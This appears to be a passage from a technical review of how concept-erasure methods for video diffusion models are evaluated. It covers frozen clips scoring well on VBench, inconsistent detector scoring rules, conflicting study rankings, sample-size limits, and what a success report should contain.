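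The volunteers' votes and the X-CLIP scores therefore favor the same method, but the difference is large in the votes and almost zero in the average X-CLIP score. Picture quality may have influenced the volunteers' answers about the motion. In one VideoEraser clip the shoes vanish from a kicking foot, and in another a phantom hand appears on a box. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* does not report votes for individual motions, so readers can't check whether the two measures agree clip by clip. The volunteers also compared two videos without saying whether either was free of the action.

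Rudnik and colleagues didn't check Qwen3-VL's results on motion against human judgments or X-CLIP. They gave the model only the action's name as a definition, which doesn't settle whether a quick walk counts as running. This ambiguity matters most for the row where walking is the replacement.

For skeleton motion, the usual measure of how well a motion matches its text is a flawed test of erasure, because on a violent prompt a random motion would score better than a sensible safe one. De Matteis and colleagues therefore remove the violent word and measure the distance between the motion and the remaining text, such as "A person gives a ***". A lower distance is better. This works on HumanML3D, where the retrained MoMask scores 4.50 and the unedited one 5.59. On Motion-X the order reverses, with 10.43 for the retrained model and 9.29 for the unedited one, so the score can be better for a model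 that still produces violence.

### When the clip simply stops moving

A frozen clip contains no kick, so it will pass every test for the kick. It will also do well on several quality scores, because a person who stands still is easy to draw smoothly and consistently. In FOMO's motion tests, dynamic degree fell from 0.73 to 0.40, while average smoothness rose from 0.991 to 0.994 and subject consistency from 0.944 to 0.969.

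Skeleton models fail in this way too. De Matteis and colleagues saw some figures stop moving after erasure with UCE and RECE. Wang and colleagues acknowledge "stationary-like patterns" and sliding feet in SafeMo. However, they count a greater distance from real violent motion as better erasure, so a motionless figure would score well. The stronger version of SafeMo reaches a distance of 31.1 on HumanML3D, while the same backbone retrained without violence reaches 3.0. The variety of SafeMo's motions on violent prompts also drops, from 7.3 to 5.0.

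The MUTE paper reports that people still move slightly and that the camera keeps its path, but this is based on looking at examples. The paper gives no dynamic degree for MUTE or VideoEraser, so some of either method's success could come from clips that barely move.

Less movement isn't always a fault. FOMO's model with jumping erased learned to show people standing still, so a dynamic degree of 0.10 may be correct. A tester can check this by giving the unedited model the replacement prompt and measuring the movement in its clips. If the unedited model scores 0.60 for "a person standing still in a busy street" and the erased model scores 0.10 for "a person jumping in a busy street", the edit has probably removed the traffic's movement as well as the jump.

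## Checking the result: lost motion, detector error and claims that do not compare

Erasing an object or nudity can also unintentionally stop a clip from moving. On Open-Sora, 57.6 per cent of the unedited model's clips contain real movement, but only 19.4 per cent do when VideoEraser is set to remove nudity. Fan and colleagues measured this on VBench's ordinary prompts, so the loss affects clips that have nothing to do with nudity. Yet VideoEraser also has the best score for smooth motion in their comparison.

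### How a frozen clip earns good marks

VBench scores motion smoothness by dropping alternate frames, having a second network redraw them from their neighbours and measuring the error. If a ball is at positions 0, 6 and 10 in three successive frames, the network would probably place the ball in the middle frame at 5, halfway between the other two positions, for an error of 1. If the ball stays at position 0 throughout, the error is zero.

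Subject consistency measures how similar the subject's image features stay from frame to frame, so it also tends to rise as movement disappears. Dynamic degree falls, because it is the share of clips in which optical flow (an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames) exceeds a threshold.

| Method on Open-Sora | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
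| Unedited model | 98.21 | 95.80 | 57.64 |
| SAFREE | 98.09 | 94.92 | 51.39 |
| Negative prompting | 97.86 | 93.45 | 48.61 |
| VideoEraser | 99.12 | 93.77 | 19.44 |
| T2VUnlearning | 98.05 | 94.70 | 44.72 |
| EraseAnything++ | 98.17 | 95.21 | 55.83 |

The smoothness scores differ by little more than a point, while dynamic degree ranges from 19 to 58. Fan and colleagues therefore don't rank VideoEraser's smoothness score. They expected its subject consistency to be high too, but it is the second lowest. They attribute this to the nearly still pictures drifting slowly over 129 frames, which is plausible because VBench also compares each frame with the first.

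It is unclear whether VideoEraser freezes clips on other backbones. Li and colleagues found that it lowered smoothness on Wan2.1 from 98.5 to 95.7, and Liao and colleagues found that it lowered smoothness on all three of their backbones, including from 87.4 to 82.1 on CogVideoX-2B. Freezing should raise smoothness, so these clips may be jerky rather than still, but neither team measured VideoEraser's dynamic degree. Li and colleagues identify SAFREE as the method with near-static output, although it keeps most of its movement on Open-Sora.

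Averaging several VBench scores can hide a complete loss of motion. Li and colleagues average subject consistency, motion smoothness, lack of flicker, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. On this average, unedited Wan2.1 scores 84.97 and FADE scores 84.22. A model that returned a still photograph for every prompt, with the same aesthetic and imaging quality as unedited Wan2.1, would score about 100 on each of the first three measures. Its average would be (300 + 64.3 + 67.2) / 5 = 86.3, higher than the unedited model's.

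Dynamic degree can also miss lost motion, because a clip counts in full as soon as it passes the threshold. In Liao and colleagues' test, every clip from both unedited CogVideoX-2B and CleanVideo passed. They conclude that CleanVideo doesn't work by making videos static. The result rules out frozen clips, but each clip could have lost half its movement and still passed. They also describe the score as unchanged on all three backbones, although it fell from 100 to 95.35 on CogVideoX-5B. Comparing the amount of optical flow in each clip with that in the unedited model's clip for the same prompt and seed would reveal smaller losses.

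### Fréchet Video Distance and the choice of prompts

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) can register lost motion because it compares whole clips. A pretrained video network turns each clip into a list of features. The tester then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features for real clips ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

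With a single feature, the FVD is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature measures movement, and real clips have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A model with a mean of 9 and the same standard deviation scores 1 + 0 = 1. A model whose clips hardly move, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, scores 81 + 4 = 85. FADE raised the FVD on neutral prompts by only 7.8 per cent, so it is unlikely to have frozen most of those clips. But the FVD also depends on everything else the network detects, so a rise could equally come from blur or odd colours.

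An FVD is also meaningless without the unedited model's value on the same prompts. For unedited Wan2.1, Li and colleagues report 147.3 on neutral prompts, 168.3 on prompts that name two objects and 204.3 in the style test. A method with an FVD of 180 could therefore look harmful or harmless depending on the prompts.

Neutral prompts are an easy test for methods that switch off when the target concept is absent. FADE's router leaves all the adapters inactive on most such prompts, so its FVD and VBench results mainly measure the effect of its mild closed-form edit. CleanVideo's combined gate likewise stays below 0.035 on harmless prompts. Damage is more likely on prompts close to the target, so a preservation test should include many of them, such as a clothed swimmer when the target is nudity or an English garden when the target is the English springer.

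Human ratings of quality can miss lost motion. In Fan and colleagues' study of object erasure, participants rated clips for clean erasure, fit with the prompt, preservation of the subject, consistency over time and freedom from artefacts. EraseAnything++ came first on all five. Participants did not rate how much the clips moved, though a missing action should lower the rating for fit with the prompt.

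### One frame, four object scores

Most object tests use ResNet-50, an image classifier that divides its confidence among 1,000 classes. Researchers turn its output into a score in at least four ways. In the earlier example, an erased model draws a beagle instead of an English springer. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.62 to beagle, 0.20 to another hound, 0.05 to English springer and 0.005 to the other nine test objects combined.

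| Rule | Score for English springer |
|---|---|
| Is it the first guess? | 0 |
| Is it among the first five guesses? | 1 |
| Its probability among all 1,000 classes | 0.05 |
| Its probability among the ten test classes | 0.91 |

Ye and colleagues count the classifier's first guess, Liao and colleagues use the first five, Xu and colleagues average the probability over all classes, and Li and colleagues restrict the classifier to ten classes. The last row assumes that Li and colleagues rescale the ten probabilities to add up to 1. None of these rules is wrong, but the same picture can count as a complete success or an almost complete failure depending on the rule.

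The difference can be just as large in published results. For CogVideoX-5B with the chain saw erased by VideoEraser, Xu and colleagues report a score below 0.5 per cent, while Liao and colleagues find the chain saw in 34.2 per cent of frames. Both could be right about the same clips, because when a classifier gives its top class a high probability, the class ranked fifth can have a probability of only 0.004.

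Partial depictions, such as the back of a garbage truck or a parachute canopy without its lines, are hard to score under any rule. A classifier trained on complete, centred objects may miss them, although a viewer would recognise them at once. These misses matter most for the any-frame rate, where a single one can cause a leaking clip to be counted as clean.

### Nudity, faces and styles

NudeNet returns a label and a confidence for each body part it finds. Xu and colleagues use a confidence threshold of 0.6, as do Liao and colleagues, but tests with the same threshold can still count different body parts. Liao and colleagues count exposed female breasts, genitals and anuses. In their tests on the image generator Flux, Fan and colleagues also count armpits, bellies, feet, buttocks and male breasts. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 62 per cent of their detections for the unedited model.

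| Method on Flux | All detections | Female breasts and genitals only |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 605 | 171 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 153 |
| MACE | 256 | 65 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 36 |
| UCE | 173 | 43 |

UCE has the fewest detections overall, but EraseAnything++ has the fewest explicit ones. Counting exposed bellies as nudity also penalises a method for drawing someone in a swimsuit, which is often what the developer wanted. For video, Fan and colleagues say only that they count frames with any nudity-related tag, so readers can't tell which labels they included.

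For faces, some researchers measure similarity to the target person and others use a detector with a fixed list of celebrities. Li and colleagues used such a detector to test VideoEraser. After erasure, recognition of the 30 erased celebrities was 19.8 per cent, and recognition of ten others had fallen from 90.8 to 74.5 per cent. Both kinds of score also fall when the face turns away, blurs or disappears, so a test of face erasure needs a count of frames that still contain a visible face.

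Style scores have no natural zero. Li and colleagues use CLIP, a network that compares images and text, to measure how closely each frame resembles the painter's real works. They don't say what an ordinary photograph would score, so readers can't tell whether FADE's average of 35.4 means the style is gone. Subject matter can also affect the score, since a photograph of haystacks may resemble a Monet because of the haystacks. Liao and colleagues use a forced choice among five painters, in which guessing would score about 20 per cent, so a style score of 35 means different things in the two studies.

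### A check with three judges

The best published check on a detector is for object erasure. Li and colleagues had the same clips scored by ResNet-50, by a video-language model (Qwen3.6-27B, which processed every frame) and by people who didn't know which method had produced each clip.

| Judge | Unedited Wan2.1 | FADE | VideoEraser | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 77.8 | 4.9 | 15.5 | 60.1 |
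| Video-language judge | 73.6 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 56.7 |
| People | 74 | 5 | 15 | 57 |

All three measures give the same ranking, so a quirk of the classifier doesn't explain FADE's lead over VideoEraser. The numbers are also closer than one would expect for three different quantities: average confidence, the share of frames with a "yes", and an average rating from 0 to 4 rescaled to 100.

The agreement doesn't show that the judges would find the same brief leaks. A human score of 5 is an average rating of 0.2, which could come from an unmistakable object in one clip in 20 or a faint trace in one clip in five. Li and colleagues don't publish the number of raters or how often they agreed. Xie and colleagues ask raters for a yes or no on each clip and report Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when raters agree no more often than chance. Yes-or-no answers can also be reported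 directly as a share of clips.

### Two studies with opposite rankings

Two studies disagree on whether T2VUnlearning or VideoEraser is better at erasing several objects. With five objects erased from CogVideoX-2B, Liao and colleagues found the target in 32.1 per cent of frames with T2VUnlearning and 62.4 per cent with VideoEraser. With all the test objects erased from Wan2.1, Li and colleagues found average scores of 65.7 for T2VUnlearning and 15.5 for VideoEraser.

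Other comparisons of the same two methods are inconclusive. In the table below, lower is better. Each row uses the same measure for both methods, but the measure varies between rows. The Open-Sora figures are averages of five scores from Fan and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge. Li and colleagues tested Wan2.1, and Liao and colleagues tested CogVideoX-2B and HunyuanVideo.

| Backbone and test | T2VUnlearning | VideoEraser |
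|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, ten objects, one at a time | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| CogVideoX-2B, five objects at once | 32.1 | 62.4 |
| CogVideoX-2B, visible blood | 56 | 43 |
| CogVideoX-2B, gore | 48 | 70 |
| HunyuanVideo, nudity | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| Open-Sora, five kinds of unsafe content | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| Wan2.1, all test objects at once | 65.7 | 15.5 |
| Wan2.1, two erased objects in one prompt | 56.5 | 12.9 |

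The backbone could explain part of the conflict. Ye and colleagues designed T2VUnlearning for CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, which use joint attention, and published no settings for Wan. VideoEraser also did better than T2VUnlearning in the motion-erasure tests on Wan2.1. But T2VUnlearning can erase from a Wan model, since in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* it cut the rate for objects on Wan2.2 from 61.8 to 24.5 per cent.

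The backbone can't explain why the two studies report different results for VideoEraser, because their results also differ on CogVideoX-2B (18.3 against 62.4). Liao and colleagues' separate results for each object support the earlier suggestion that the setup for several concepts explains the difference. The table covers the same five objects and again gives the share of frames that contain the target.

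| Method on CogVideoX-2B | One at a time | Five at once |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Negative prompting | 33.7% | 78.8% |
| SAFREE | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| VideoEraser | 13.3% | 62.4% |
| T2VUnlearning | 6.8% | 32.1% |
| CleanVideo | 2.5% | 4.0% |

For the French horn, VideoEraser's rate rose from 0.9 to 69.1 per cent. SAFREE, which has a separate vector for each keyword, lost little. VideoEraser, which uses a single averaged vector, and negative prompting, which uses a single prediction, lost the most. This suggests that Liao and colleagues combined the five names into one target for both methods, while Li and colleagues may have kept the names separate.

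Sampling settings can also affect the result. Xu and colleagues use a guidance scale of 6 for CogVideoX, 7.5 for LaVie and 15 for ModelScope. In the earlier example, the remnant's 0.02 shift in the prediction grows to 0.12 at a scale of 6 and 0.30 at a scale of 15, so a faint trace could be invisible in one test and clear in another.

Each team also has an incentive to tune its own method more carefully than its rivals'. Liao and colleagues ran SAFREE, T2VUnlearning and VideoEraser with their published settings, but chose the number of directions for their own method, CleanVideo, using results on a test set. Published settings may not suit a new backbone or the erasure of five concepts at once. Still, methods don't always do worse when a rival team tests them. Ye and colleagues tested their own method on CogVideoX-2B and found the erased object among the classifier's top five predictions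 in 22.9 per cent of frames. Liao and colleagues tested the same method with different prompts and found the object in only 4.4 per cent.

Some comparisons may reuse earlier figures instead of reporting a new run. Fan and colleagues' Open-Sora results repeat figures from CogVideoX-2B, and their object class score of 87.00 for T2VUnlearning equals the one Ye and colleagues published for HunyuanVideo.

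A fair test would run each method on both CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.1, erasing one concept and then five, with the same prompts and classifier rule throughout. Until someone does this, a developer should test both methods on the backbone they plan to use, with the concepts they plan to erase.

### How many clips are enough

If a model leaks in a share $p$ of its clips, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ independent clips is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest leak rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95 per cent confidence. For 25 clips, the result is the 11 per cent limit mentioned earlier:

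$$(1-p)^{25} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.113$$

A model that leaks in one clip out of nine could pass a 25-clip test without a failure. If 100 clips are all clean, the upper limit on the leak rate is 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the detector never misses a leak.

The limit is even higher if the clips aren't independent. Li and colleagues generated 25 clips per object from five prompts, with five random seeds each. If a prompt's wording largely determines whether the concept returns, five clips from that prompt provide little more information than one. A standard correction divides the number of clips by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of clips per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between clips from the same prompt.

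| Correlation within a prompt | Effective number of clips | Highest leak rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 13.9 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 30% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Twenty-five prompts with one clip each would be a better use of the same computing time. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* uses a single seed, 42, for everything except styles. This avoids repeating prompts but doesn't show how much the result depends on that seed.

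Ranking two methods takes many more clips than ruling out a bad one. In one of Liao and colleagues' attack tests, 22 of 100 clips were unsafe with CleanVideo and 27 with T2VUnlearning. If the clips are independent, the standard error of that five-point difference is about six points, and detecting a true difference that small reliably would take over 1,100 clips per method. Both methods were tested on the same 100 prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might be more sensitive, but the paper reports only the totals. The reversal between blood and gore also comes from small tests, with 24 prompts for blood and 12 for gore.

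### Suppression and removal

Even a large, well-scored test shows only what the model does with the tested prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit can stop a diffusion model from showing a concept. It can interfere with the guidance that steers generation towards the concept, or it can make the concept less likely even without a prompt, possibly removing it altogether. With ordinary prompts, the concept can be equally absent from the output in both cases. Audits such as Xie and colleagues' find that video models often retain the concept after erasure, so clips that do not show it are not proof that it has been removed from the weights.

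### What a report of success should contain

- The exact backbone, guidance scale, number of denoising steps and clip length, and the number of concepts erased from the tested model.
- The any-frame rate and the frame average from the same clips, with the number of frames examined in each.
- The detector's labels, scoring rule and threshold, and its error rates on clips that people have checked.
- The unedited model's results on the same prompts and seeds.
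- Dynamic degree or the amount of optical flow alongside smoothness, including on harmless prompts close to the target.
- The number of prompts, the number of seeds per prompt and a confidence limit for the leak rate.
- Ratings from people who don't know which method made each clip, with the number of raters and their agreement.
- The settings for every rival method, including how it handled several concepts at once.
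- A plain statement of whether the claim covers only the tested prompts or also what remains in the weights.
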